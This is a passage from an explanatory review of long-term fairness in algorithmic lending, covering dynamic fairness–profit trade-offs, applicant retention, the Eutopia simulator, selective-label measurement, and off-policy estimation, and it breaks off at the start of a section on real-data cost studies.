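(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

for different values of λ, the fairness weight. The lender's loss is the negative of its profit, or a penalty for wrong decisions. Each weight gives a policy that is Pareto-optimal on the old data, and a higher weight gives a policy at least as fair, at an equal or greater cost to the lender.

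They then apply each policy once, let the scores change, and apply the same cut-offs to the new scores. A fairer policy dominates a less fair one if, in this second round, it does at least as well on both loss and unfairness and strictly better on one of them. For the lender's side, this requires

rise in loss under the less fair policy − rise in loss under the fairer policy ≥ extra loss from the fairer policy on the old data

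where each rise is the change in loss from the old population to the new one. Suppose the less fair policy earns 10 on the old data and 9 on the population it creates, while the fairer policy earns 9.5 and then 9.8. The left side is 1 − (−0.3) = 1.3 and the right side is 0.5, so the condition holds. The other half of the condition is that the fairer policy keeps its advantage in fairness as the population changes.

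These inequalities restate the definition of dominance, and the main theorem shows when it occurs. The reasoning rests on an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point. In the worked example, her repayment chance is 0.8, so lending to her earns nothing on average. If she repays, her chance rises to 0.9 and the next loan earns 0.5 on average. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Accepting her in the first round therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the bank's expected profit in the second, while refusing her adds nothing. This means a bank can lower its cut-off slightly with almost no loss of profit now and gain a worthwhile amount later.

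Whether a higher fairness weight leads the bank to do this depends on the kind of fairness. Rawlsian fairness aims to reduce the loss of the worse-off group, measured for instance by its rejection rate. Under this definition, a higher weight never lowers either group's approval rate. If accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes her less costly to the lender than refusing her would, some fairer policy dominates every policy with a small enough weight, including the profit-maximising one.

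Egalitarian fairness aims to reduce the difference between the groups' losses, and giving it more weight may raise the cut-off for the advantaged group. If it does, the lender loses some good borrowers, so it benefits overall only if it gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group also must not overtake the advantaged one, or the difference could grow in the opposite direction.

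Some measures, such as equal opportunity, count only refusals of people who would have repaid. If a refusal lowers a person's chance of repayment more than a default would, a stricter policy can score better on such a measure by making people less qualified, because they no longer count as wrongly refused.

### How much weight on fairness the FICO data support

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theory on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the FICO data, 88% white and 12% Black. A repaid loan earned 1 and a default cost 5, so the lender broke even at a repayment chance of 0.83. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal by 50. The most profitable cut-off score was about 600 for white applicants and 655 for Black applicants.

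The cut-off for white applicants hardly moved under Rawlsian fairness. The table shows the smallest weight whose policy was not dominated by a fairer one, under three assumptions about how much repaying a loan raises a borrower's score.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest undominated weight | Cut-off for Black applicants | Borrower's break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 0.80 |
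| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 0.50 |

The more a borrower gains by repaying, the further the lender could lower the cut-off before profit and fairness conflicted again. The changes in the cut-off are easier to interpret than the weights, because the weights depend on how the researchers scaled the two objectives. In the middle case, the cut-off drops by 75 points.

Under egalitarian fairness, by contrast, the lender did best in the second round with no weight on fairness. At a weight near 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants had risen from 600 to 700. White applicants are the large majority, so the profit lost on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants. A lender that achieves fairness by levelling down therefore shouldn't expect later profits to cover the cost.

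The size of the penalty for refusal doesn't affect these results, because someone below the cut-off stays below it and the lender refuses her again at no cost. The size would affect the groups' scores, but the charts for these runs show the lender's loss and the rejection rates, not average scores. When a repaid loan adds only 37.5 points, the range in which a loan helps the borrower but not the lender is narrow, from 0.80 to 0.83. A cut-off of 620 might bring in people whose scores would fall.

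The comparison also leaves out the first round, in which the fairer policy costs the lender more. That cost is negligible for a very small change in the cut-off, and the theorem's conclusion still holds. But a drop of 75 or 100 points may cost enough in the first round to leave the lender worse off over the two rounds together, even if the lender is better off in the second.

### Gains in accuracy from less qualified people

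A lender's profit depends only on the people it approves, whereas accuracy also counts refusals, penalising a policy for turning away someone who would have repaid. Because of this difference, a policy can be rewarded for harmful decisions.

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and that this chance falls to 20% if she defaults but stays at 50% if she repays. If the bank refuses her in both rounds, its second refusal has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it lends to her in the first round, its chance of error in the second is 20% if it refuses her after a default and 50% if she repaid, or 35% on average. Lending makes the bank's second decision more accurate on average because a default makes her a more obvious bad risk, which also lowers her average chance of repayment from 50% to 35%.

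Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme version in which a default lowers a score by 150 points and scores can never rise. As the fairness weight increased, more Black applicants got loans, and their average qualification fell. The lender's loss never improved when costs were based on profit, but it did when they were based on accuracy, so under accuracy-based costs fairer policies dominated those with small weights. Both versions produced the same decisions, so the apparent benefit to both sides came entirely from measuring utility by accuracy. This is a concern for studies such as Hu and Zhang's, which use accuracy in place of profit.

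### Patience, competition and the first lender

According to both papers, a one-round calculation can exaggerate the cost of fairness because it leaves out later profit from people at or below the lender's break-even point who become better risks after a loan. Their fairness results aren't equivalent, since Jabbari and Wang measure the state gap, while Valdrighi and colleagues measure rejection rates after one round of change in their experiments. Neither paper shows that a real lender has recovered the cost of a fairness requirement.

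Both papers also assume a fixed link between score and repayment, so a borrower whose score rises becomes more likely to repay. But repaying a loan might raise her score without making her more likely to repay the next one. If the borrower in the earlier example still had a repayment chance of 0.7 after repaying, the bank would lose another 0.5 on average on each later loan. Neither paper has data on how lending to people below the break-even point changes their later ability to repay.

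Each model also has only one lender, so the lender that takes the first risk collects all the later profit. In practice, a borrower with a good record can move to a competitor. For the first bank, losing borrowers this way has the same effect as discounting. If it keeps 90% of its borrowers from one loan to the next and has a discount factor of 0.9, it should plan as if the factor were 0.81. If more than about 41% of borrowers left before each new loan, even a bank that didn't discount at all would never recover its expected loss of 0.5.

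Real loan records from Rwanda show borrowers making this move. Agarwal, Kigabo and colleagues (2021), in *Serving the Underserved*, studied a government-subsidised programme that set up a credit cooperative in each of the country's 416 municipalities. They used a register of all formal loans to individuals from 2008 to 2016, which lenders could also consult. About 8% of the cooperatives' first-time borrowers later got loans from commercial banks. These borrowers were less likely to default, before and after they moved, than similar borrowers who stayed with the cooperatives. The banks gave them larger, cheaper and longer loans.

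A loss of 8% is far below the level that would wipe out the return in the example, but the cooperatives lost some of their safest customers, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the remaining pool could become increasingly risky. They attribute the losses partly to regulation and tight balance sheets, which stopped the cooperatives from keeping these borrowers, so the figure might differ elsewhere. The study doesn't compare demographic groups or test a fairness requirement.

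According to Cetorelli and Peretto, some studies find that credit is more available where banks compete less, but the overall evidence doesn't settle whether competition helps or hurts. A similar question arises in hiring and college admissions. In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024) study several institutions that select from the same pool of applicants, where favouring an under-represented group may enlarge the pool in later rounds. An institution that accepts a loss to favour the group would share the larger pool with its competitors.

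Here the borrower's interests diverge from the first lender's. The Rwandan borrowers who moved to banks got better terms, and poverty fell in municipalities where the cooperatives began lending, especially where more borrowers went on to banks. Tying borrowers to the first lender would protect its return but also deny them the cheaper loans they had earned by repaying.

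## When rejected people stop applying

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and it approves 500 in group A and 200 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. If 600 of the 800 people refused in B stop applying and everyone else applies again the next year, the bank can make the same decisions and approve 200 of B's 400 applicants. The approval rate is then 50% in both groups, but B receives no more loans than before. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are calculated only over applicants, so they can improve when rejected people stop applying.

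Research on this effect consists mainly of mathematical models and simulations. One early study also surveyed people, but about autocomplete software rather than loans.

### How small differences in retention grow

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered services such as speech recognition, which people stop using if it works badly for them. They use "representation disparity" for high accuracy overall combined with low accuracy for a minority. It arises because training usually minimises the average error, to which a small group contributes little. Their model of each group's size is:

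next number of users = current number × share who stay + new arrivals

If the share of a group's users who stay each round is constant, the group's number of users settles at the number of new arrivals per round divided by the share who leave. With 1,000 arrivals per group each round, a group that keeps 90% of its users settles at 10,000, and a group that keeps 80% settles at 5,000. The smaller group then counts for less when the developers retrain the system, so its error rate rises and more of its members leave. In one simulation, the two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations made them diverge, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data.

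In a survey by Hashimoto and colleagues, 1,000 crowdworkers copied tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using autocomplete, then answered whether they would keep using it. Among those given African-American English tweets, a training method that gives extra weight to high-error examples raised the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. If those rates held, this group of users would level off at twice the size it would reach at 0.7. But the researchers assigned the dialects, and people may not do what they say they will. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, because the people it protects may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

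Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added fairness constraints to this kind of model. When the groups' scores don't change, their relative size settles at:

size of A / size of B = (arrivals in A / arrivals in B) × (share of B who leave / share of A who leave)

A constraint therefore keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. In the main simulations, people left because of wrong decisions, and equal error rates kept the groups in proportion. A common cut-off, demographic parity and equal opportunity each let one group dominate, even in some cases where the other group had more arrivals.

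### The lending loop in Eutopia

*Simulating Eutopia* applies this idea to lending. Its simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data. The men are $13,200 richer on average. As in the earlier lending simulators, loans change borrowers' finances, but in Eutopia wealth also affects who applies next.

The average loan is $30,000. If the borrower repays, the lender earns $5,400 and the borrower gains $5,100. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole $30,000, but the borrower's wealth stays the same. Each person's chance of default is fixed throughout the simulation, from 5% for the richest members of each group to 25% for the poorest. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 15.3%, so lending to everyone is only just profitable.

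A group's application rate is:

4 × max(0.5, 2 × (1 + 2 × (group's mean wealth / overall mean wealth − 1))) + 0.3 × Σ over past approvals e^(−2 × time since approval)

The second part is a Hawkes (self-exciting) process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Here, each approval in a group slightly increases the number of applications from that group, by at most about 0.15. A refusal has no direct effect, so when the lender often refuses a group, the group's applications drop mainly because it falls behind in wealth. They never stop entirely, because the first part has a minimum.

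The first part accounts for most of the inequality. If men are 10% richer than women, it makes them apply 21% more often. They then get more loans and become richer still. If the lender approves everyone, this continues until men apply about 10.6 times as often as women. In the simulation of that policy, men's wealth grew 10.2 times as fast as women's. Eutopia assumes this formula rather than estimating it from real applicants, so it can show what follows if people behave this way, but not whether they do.

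### Objectives and learners

The lender maximises profit plus a weighted fairness term. This term can be the sum of the two groups' results, the result of the worse-off group, or a penalty on the gap between the groups. Each can apply to decisions or to wealth, giving six combinations. For decisions, the result is the approval rate among creditworthy applicants, as in equal opportunity. Eutopia counts people as creditworthy if a model predicts from census data that they earn over $50,000, which is not the same as being likely to repay.

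The paper compares two main kinds of reinforcement learning. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats the population's behaviour as fixed. A performative learner also calculates how a change in its policy would affect later wealth and applications. It does this by running a simplified copy of the simulator with the same rules, but a real lender would have to estimate those rules. The ordinary learner trained beforehand in a version that reset everyone's wealth after each episode of 200 rounds, while the performative learner trained in conditions like those of the final test. Differences in their results could therefore reflect the training conditions as well as the learning method.

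In five of the six combinations, the ordinary learner ended up approving nearly everyone. It earned about 1.1 million and left a wealth gap of over 3,100 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). The performative learner did much better. The table shows its main results after 3,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Objective | Profit, millions | Wealth gap | Average wealth gained, men / women | Never got a loan, men / women |
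|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 1,490 / 320 | Not reported |
| Profit, with a penalty on the approval gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 1,430 / 360 | 24% / 21% |
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 4.91 | 46.5 | 770 / 740 | 1% / 1% |

Penalising the wealth gap costs the lender about 35% of its profit and closes about 96% of the gap. Penalising the approval gap costs less than 1% and closes 8%, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

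Compared with the profit-only policy, the wealth penalty more than doubles women's average wealth gain and roughly halves men's, as calculated from the reported gaps and growth ratios. This isn't pure levelling down, because women benefit, but men lose more on average than women gain.

The profit lost to the wealth penalty also depends on the baseline. A lender that knew everyone's chance of default and approved every loan with a positive expected profit would earn 8.96 million. A lender using the wealth penalty earns 45% less.

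### Why the approval penalty stopped working

The limit on the approval gap was 10 percentage points. The weight on the fairness penalty rose while the gap exceeded this limit and fell otherwise. The learner soon met the limit, and within 40 episodes the weight had dropped to almost zero, so from then on the lender was in effect maximising profit.

This limit is unusually easy to meet in Eutopia because default risks have the same range in both groups. A lender that approves the safest people in each group will therefore approve similar shares of both. If the groups differed in risk, equal approval rates would cost the lender more, and the limit might keep affecting its decisions.

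By the end, the lender had approved 65% of applications from each group, so an auditor who looked only at approval rates would have found no difference. But because men had filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, the average man had received 318 loans and the average woman 80.

The approval penalty also left many people in both groups without loans, because the lender refused the riskiest applicants and their risk never changed. Men were slightly more likely than women never to get a loan, even though the average man applied more than 480 times. With that many applications per person, the results describe the model's long-run behavior rather than a realistic borrowing history.

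The penalty on the wealth gap rewards loans to the poorer group and discourages loans to the richer one while a gap exists. The lender approved 58–59% of applications from each group, and the two groups applied about equally often. Nearly everyone got at least one loan, but the tenth of each group with the most loans received 20–21% of that group's loans.

The wealth penalty succeeds here for the reason Zhang and colleagues identified. It equalises wealth, and in Eutopia wealth largely determines how often people apply. If people stopped applying mainly because they were refused, equal wealth might not keep both groups applying.

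### Gaps that cancel between runs

One of the other objectives, which raises the approval rate of the worse-off group, earned 6.71 million with a reported wealth gap of 207.9. The standard deviation of that gap over the ten runs is given as 1,328.7, which is impossible if 207.9 is an average of ten gaps that can't be negative. The standard deviation of ten such numbers is at most 657, when nine are zero and one is 2,079. This inconsistency casts doubt on whether the objective is a better compromise than penalising the wealth gap, as it looks from the reported averages.

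The paper's appendix explains the discrepancy. The researchers averaged each group's wealth over the runs first and only then took the difference. Men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, so the gaps partly cancelled. The typical size of the gap in one run, measured as a root mean square, is:

typical gap = √(reported gap² + 0.9 × standard deviation²)

| Objective | Reported gap | Standard deviation | Typical gap |
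|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 110 | 1,186 |
| Approval gap | 1,087 | 332 | 1,132 |
| Approval rate of the worse-off group | 208 | 1,329 | 1,278 |
| Sum of approval rates | 535 | 1,187 | 1,247 |
| Wealth gap | 46.5 | 82 | 91 |

None of the three objectives based on approvals reliably narrowed the gap. Two of them mainly made it harder to predict which group would end up richer. The result for the wealth penalty changes much less, since by this measure the penalty closes 92% of the gap instead of 96%.

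Basing the objective on wealth does not by itself prevent a gap between the groups. Women ended up ahead by 1,956 when the lender maximised the sum of the groups' wealth gains, and by 3,082 when it maximised the poorer group's gain. In both cases, the lender favoured women early on, and the application process then amplified their lead. Only the gap penalty counteracts a lead by either group.

### How far the main result can be trusted

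The 4.91 million result comes from a version of the wealth penalty with its weight fixed at 1.87. All the other fairness objectives used a weight that adjusted during the run. With an adjusting weight, the wealth penalty yielded only 1.30 million, a loss of 83%, and left a reported gap of 71.9. The average gap within a single run was 252.

*Simulating Eutopia* attributes the success of the wealth penalty partly to a weight that keeps adjusting as the gap reopens. That can't explain its best result, where the weight never changed. The paper also doesn't test a fixed weight on the approval gap, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the two penalties comes from measuring wealth and how much from keeping the weight above zero.

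The robustness tests also used the adjusting weight. Doubling the strength of the population's response raised the average gap from 252 to 1,201, and results varied widely between runs. Doubling the initial wealth gap raised the average gap to 673, and halving the initial wealth gap raised the average to 497, but both increases are within the variation between runs. The fixed-weight version might be more stable, but the paper doesn't report any robustness tests of it.

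The evidence also doesn't establish that a lender needs performative learning. Soft actor-critic, another ordinary learning algorithm, earned 5.26 million with a reported gap of 8 when its objective penalised the wealth gap. Both figures are better than the performative learner's, though gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled here as well. The paper leaves this algorithm out of its main comparison because it settled on almost the same cut-off under most of the objectives. That is a reasonable objection to using the algorithm to compare objectives, but it doesn't weaken the result under this one.

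Two assumptions about borrowers also matter. First, default costs them nothing, so a loan can never make anyone poorer. If a default cost twice what a borrower gains by repaying, as in Liu and colleagues' model, the riskiest borrowers would still gain on average, because they repay 75% of the time. But their expected gain on an average loan would fall by two-thirds, from $3,825 to $1,275.

Second, people's chances of default never change, even when they repay many loans and become rich. This rules out the investment effect from the previous section, where a lender accepts an early loss on borrowers who later become profitable. If wealth made people less likely to default, fairness might cost the lender less than 35%.

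### Does profit maximisation widen the gap?

Srinivasan describes a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues in which a lender that met equal opportunity widened the credit gap more than a profit-maximising lender did. In Eutopia, the two kinds of lender leave similar wealth gaps, and the paper concludes that profit maximisation is equally harmful in the long run.

The simulations give different results because the gap has a different cause in each. In D'Amour and colleagues' version, defaults lower credit scores, so a profit-maximising lender limits the damage by refusing riskier applicants. In Eutopia, defaults do no damage, and people fall behind because they get fewer loans. Men apply more often, and neither a profit-maximising lender nor one that only equalises approval rates offsets this.

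A model that included both the damage from defaults and the wealth people miss out on by not borrowing could produce either result, depending on which effect was larger. "Harm" also means different things in the two cases. In Eutopia, women become richer under the profit-maximising policy, but much less so than men, while in D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the disadvantaged group's scores can fall.

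### Applicants who opt out

Dankloff and colleagues model the decision to leave more directly. In their workshop paper, which reports preliminary results, simulated people apply to a bank over five steps. Each person has ten neighbours in a social network, eight of them from her own group, and can see the bank's decisions about those who are still applying. A refused applicant leaves if at least one of these is true:

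- She would have repaid, and the bank also refused her at the previous step.
- Among her neighbours, the bank refuses her own group more often than the other group.
- She would have defaulted, so the refusal was correct.

They trained the bank's policies on 4,000 simulated people and tested them on another 1,000. One bank had no fairness constraint, and the others had to meet equal opportunity, demographic parity or a causal requirement, based on Hu and Zhang's work, that group membership should not affect approval at a later step. The table shows results at step 5, except in the column for step 2. The retention gap is the difference between groups in the share of people still applying, and a long-term unfairness of zero is perfectly fair.

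| Constraint | Accuracy | Long-term unfairness | Still applying | Retention gap, step 2 | Retention gap, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.244 | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 0.329 | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 0.610 | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Causal | 68.3% | 0.053 | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

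Without a constraint, about 8% of the disadvantaged group and 22% of the other group were still applying at the end. Long-term unfairness was lower than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave. The measure improved because disadvantaged applicants had left, not because the bank treated them better, which Dankloff and colleagues call survivorship bias.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity made retention more equal but ended with more long-term unfairness than using no constraint. Demographic parity also reversed the retention gap, with the advantaged group leaving faster. The causal policy did best on both retention and long-term unfairness but lost about 5 points of accuracy. Its long-term unfairness was low partly because the bank trained it to reduce a closely related quantity.

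The largest retention gap, 26.6 points at step 2, appeared before the bank could have refused anyone twice, so it must come from what people saw happen to their neighbours and from correct refusals. The correct refusals make the figures hard to interpret as a response to unfairness, because a group in which more people would default will lose more applicants even if the bank makes no mistakes.

With about 500 people in each group, the final retention gaps under equal opportunity and demographic parity differ by only about four people, and the paper gives no measure of the variation between runs. Dankloff and colleagues invented the rules for leaving, though they based them on research into how people judge fairness. They also note that opting out could mean switching to another lender. In that case the first bank would lose customers and data, but the people who left might still get credit.

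## Measuring fairness when rejected people's outcomes are unseen

A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determine which people's outcomes (their labels) appear in the data. Courts have the same problem with bail, since they see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

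A bank can check demographic parity from its own records, because it depends only on the bank's decisions. Equal opportunity and the gap in qualification rates also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. The research on this consists of proofs and simulations, and some of the simulations start from real data.

### What the accepted cases hide

In the first worked example, the profit-maximising bank lends only to people who score 700. In both groups, 90% of its borrowers repay, so its records show no difference between A and B. But the groups' qualification rates actually differ by 12 percentage points, and their true positive rates differ by 31.

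*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026) proves that equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population. Lending records can't be used to measure equal opportunity, because they show repayment only for people who got loans. Among those people, both groups have a true positive rate of 100%, so the gap is zero under any policy. A policy can also close the qualification gap among its borrowers by picking people with similar repayment chances from each group, even if the gap remains in the whole population.

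### Filling in the missing outcomes

The bank could instead train a model on its borrowers and use the model's predictions for the people it refused. For each group, let r be the rejection rate and e the average error on refused people, meaning their predicted chance of repayment minus their true chance. The predictions replace the truth only for refused people, so they change the group's measured qualification rate by r × e. With gaps measured as A minus B:

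measured qualification gap = true gap + (r × e in A − r × e in B)

Suppose the bank lowers its cut-off to 600. It then refuses 20% of A and 50% of B, all of whom score 500 and have a repayment chance of 0.5. If the model predicts 0.6, it overstates the chance by 0.1 in both groups. The bias is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.03, so the bank measures a gap of 9 points when the true gap is 12.

For the share of correct decisions, the bias has the opposite sign, because overstating a refused person's chance of repayment makes the refusal look more like a mistake. For equal opportunity, it is a multiplier:

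measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / measured qualification rate)

| Measure, A / B | Everyone, true outcomes | Accepted people only | Predictions for refused people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | 76% / 64%, gap 12 | 82.5% / 78%, gap 4.5 | 78% / 69%, gap 9 |
| Correct decisions | 76% / 64%, gap 12 | 82.5% / 78%, gap 4.5 | 74% / 59%, gap 15 |
| True positive rate | 87% / 61%, gap 26 | 100% / 100%, gap 0 | 85% / 57%, gap 28 |

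The same error makes the qualification gap look smaller than it is and the other two gaps look larger. The model was equally wrong about both groups, so the bias comes entirely from the difference in rejection rates. A learning algorithm could therefore shrink the measured gap just by changing whom it rejects, without making the groups any more equal.

### When a small measured gap is good enough

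The true gap can't exceed the sum of the measured gap and the bias, so it is within a given limit if each of them is at most half that limit. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a limit of 5 points, a bias of 3 points fails the test even when the measured gap is zero and the true gap is therefore only 3. For equal opportunity, the paper makes the test stricter by multiplying both half-limits by 1 − v, where v is the larger of the two groups' values of r × e / measured qualification rate.

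The bank can't check the bias directly, since e concerns people whose outcomes it never saw. The paper estimates e from past borrowers, weighting each one by how much more common such people are among the refused than among the accepted:

weight = share of refused people with these features / share of accepted people with these features

Suppose the bank approves everyone in B at 700, half of those at 600 and a tenth of those at 500. Of the people it refuses, 75% score 500 and 25% score 600. Of its borrowers, 12.5% score 500, 37.5% score 600 and 50% score 700. Dividing each score's share of refused people by its share of borrowers gives a weight of 6 at 500, two-thirds at 600 and zero at 700. If the model overstates repayment by 0.1 at 500 and is right elsewhere, its average error among borrowers is 0.0125. Weighting the borrowers raises this to 0.075, the true average error among refused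 people.

Reweighting works only if the bank has accepted at least some people of every kind it now refuses, a condition called overlap. The paper pools borrowers from all the policies tried during training, which helps to meet this condition. But the weights are only approximate, because their formula assumes the same mix of applicants under every policy, and the policies are supposed to change that mix.

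The estimate also needs a margin for chance error, which grows with the weights and shrinks with more borrowers. Even with 250,000 borrowers per group and a simple model with about ten features, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a margin of at least 0.14 at 95% confidence. To guarantee a true gap below 5 points, the two groups' rejection rates would then have to add up to less than about 18%. The theory explains the design of the paper's algorithm, but it can't be used to guarantee the results for a bank that rejects many people.

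### Training with predicted outcomes

The algorithm, SELLF, is a version of PPO that repeats four steps:

1. It makes a batch of decisions and fills in predicted outcomes for the people it refused.
2. It retrains the prediction model on accepted cases, giving more weight to those that resemble refused people.
3. It lowers the advantage of decisions, as A-PPO does, when the measured gap is more than half the limit.
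4. It penalises the policy for large weights, especially in a group with a high rejection rate.

The last step adds a penalty that makes the policy explore, accepting some people it would otherwise refuse, partly to find out what they do. Without this penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group passed 150 in one lending experiment, compared with about 10 in the other group, so one borrower represented a great many refused people. When the penalty was too strong, the policy accepted so many people that the true gap was wider than at any other setting.

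The table compares SELLF with plain PPO and with an A-PPO agent that has access to every outcome, in the three simulators described earlier. Each cell gives the true gap in percentage points, then the net reward. The last column shows a version of SELLF that rejects anyone whose approval probability is below 25%, which breaks the overlap condition.

| Simulator | Plain PPO | A-PPO, all outcomes known | SELLF | SELLF with a floor |
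|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 38 / 625 | 5 / 157 | 3 / 246 | 5 / 326 |
| Bail | 9 / −1 | 8 / −80 | 5 / −9 | 2 / −44 |
| School programme | 15 / 220 | 12 / 69 | 12 / 132 | 14 / 158 |

In lending, SELLF earned 61% less reward than plain PPO. It lost about 11 units of reward for each point of the gap it closed, compared with 14 for the agent that saw every outcome. The paper attributes SELLF's higher reward to its higher acceptance rate. The researchers trained each algorithm only once and ran it ten times, so their uncertainty ranges leave out random variation between training runs, which could easily matter for differences of a few points.

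SELLF did less well under some other definitions of fairness. When the aim in lending was an equal share of correct decisions, its gap was 7 points, compared with 4 for plain PPO, probably because SELLF approved more people who then defaulted. No method narrowed the qualification gap in lending, which stayed at 42 points even for the agent that saw every outcome. When the aim in the bail simulator was equal opportunity, the version with a floor reached a gap of zero by releasing almost nobody.

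### Lenders that use a hard cut-off

Many lenders don't randomise their decisions. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that such a lender may never correct its mistakes. If it wrongly refuses a set of people who would be profitable, a policy that keeps refusing them can still look best on the data, because the data contain no one like them. In the extreme case, the initial policy rejects an entire demographic group. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend policies that give everyone some chance of acceptance.

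Later in 2026, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo) proposed a method meant to work without randomising. It assumes that the chance of repayment can differ only by a limited amount between similar people. If borrowers with a score of 600 repay 70% of the time and the chance can change by at most 0.2 per 100 points, someone with a score of 550 must have a chance between 0.6 and 0.8. The lender then trains its model for roughly the worst case within each refused person's range.

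They tested this in a simulation based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The lender's prediction loss and the gap in its approvals closely matched those of a lender that saw all outcomes. But the fairness requirement was demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes, so the experiment can't show that the method would measure equal opportunity correctly.

The method also needs a value for the limit, which can't be estimated from the accepted cases because two populations may look identical above the cut-off and differ below it. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts or accepting some applicants at random. With 2,000 random acceptances, they estimated the limit at 0.29, nearly twice the true value of 0.15. Overestimating the limit only makes the ranges wider than necessary, and the loss rose by just 0.001.

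*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the broader question of how much we can learn from selectively observed data about the whole frontier between fairness and accuracy.

### Judging a new policy from old decisions

A bank considering a fairness requirement would like to use its existing records to predict the effects of the new policy. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, simulated this problem with Liu and colleagues' lending model. The records came from a lender that used a cut-off of 620 for both groups, and the task was to estimate the results of other cut-offs, including ones chosen for equal opportunity.

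The simplest approach is regression, which learns the expected profit at each score from past borrowers and applies it to everyone the new policy would approve. It did badly at low cut-offs, because the old lender had made few loans there. Creager and colleagues compared it with a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the same prediction and corrects it wherever the old decision agrees with the new policy:

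estimate = prediction + (actual result − prediction) / chance that the old decision agrees

Where the decisions disagree, the estimate is the prediction alone. Suppose the regression predicts a profit of 0.2 for people at some score, and the old lender approved one in ten of them. If that person repays and yields a profit of 1, the estimate for her is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8.2. The estimates for the other nine stay at 0.2, so the average over all ten is 1, which matches the profit observed for the approved person. The method gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the approval chances are correct.

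Estimating the equal opportunity gap takes another step:

true positive rate = approval rate × repayment rate among approved people / repayment rate among everyone

Selective labels hide the last quantity. Creager and colleagues estimated it by asking what would happen under policies that approve people at random. The doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than regression in both groups, and it led to policies that better balanced profit and equal opportunity.

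To get this result, they had to create overlap by reversing 10% of the old lender's decisions at random, because a cut-off alone provides none. Real lenders are unlikely to have done this. When Valdrighi and colleagues tried a doubly robust estimator on data from a hard cut-off, its results diverged.

This experiment also covers only one round. In a separate test over several rounds, Creager and colleagues gave an equal opportunity lender slightly wrong repayment probabilities by ignoring differences between the groups at the same score. This hardly affected the lender's profit but did alter how much the groups' scores changed, so a bank that watched only its profits could miss such a mistake. Charts in a workshop version, *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), show largest errors of around 0.014 units of profit, where a repaid loan earns 1, and around 20 points of score,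 where a repaid loan adds 75.

### Who pays for exploration

If the profit-maximising bank in the first worked example approved one in ten of the people it would normally refuse, its profit would fall by 39%, from 0.175 to 0.1075 per applicant. If it also refused a tenth of its good applicants, as in Creager and colleagues' data, the loss would be 49%, and it would learn nothing about repayment from those refusals. A single trial that approved 2,000 randomly chosen applicants out of 100,000 would cost much less, about 8% of one round's profit.

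Exploration also harms borrowers. Someone with a score of 500 can expect to lose 37.5 points from a loan, and half of B's members have that score, compared with a fifth of A's. Exploring at a rate of one in ten lowers B's average gain by 1.65 points and A's by about 0.5. Similarly, in the lending simulator used to test SELLF, people with the lowest scores are more likely to default than to repay, and almost half of the Black applicants start in the two lowest of ten score classes, while white applicants are spread almost evenly.

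A bank that never explores also harms people it wrongly believes would default. A bank could limit the harm from exploring by doing so only at a score of 600, where a loan still helps the borrower on average. That would cost about 9% of its profit, but the bank would still learn nothing about applicants at 500.

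## Costs measured on real lending, hiring and public services

Five studies have used records from courts, public services, lending and hiring to estimate what would be lost by making decisions fairer. The researchers each worked out what a fairer rule would have done, but nobody put those rules into practice. Four of the studies cover a single round of decisions. The fifth, on hiring, covers many rounds, but only the employer's knowledge changes between them, not the applicants.

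### Bail and public safety

An early estimate comes from Broward County, Florida. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Their model didn't use race. They then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants before trial.

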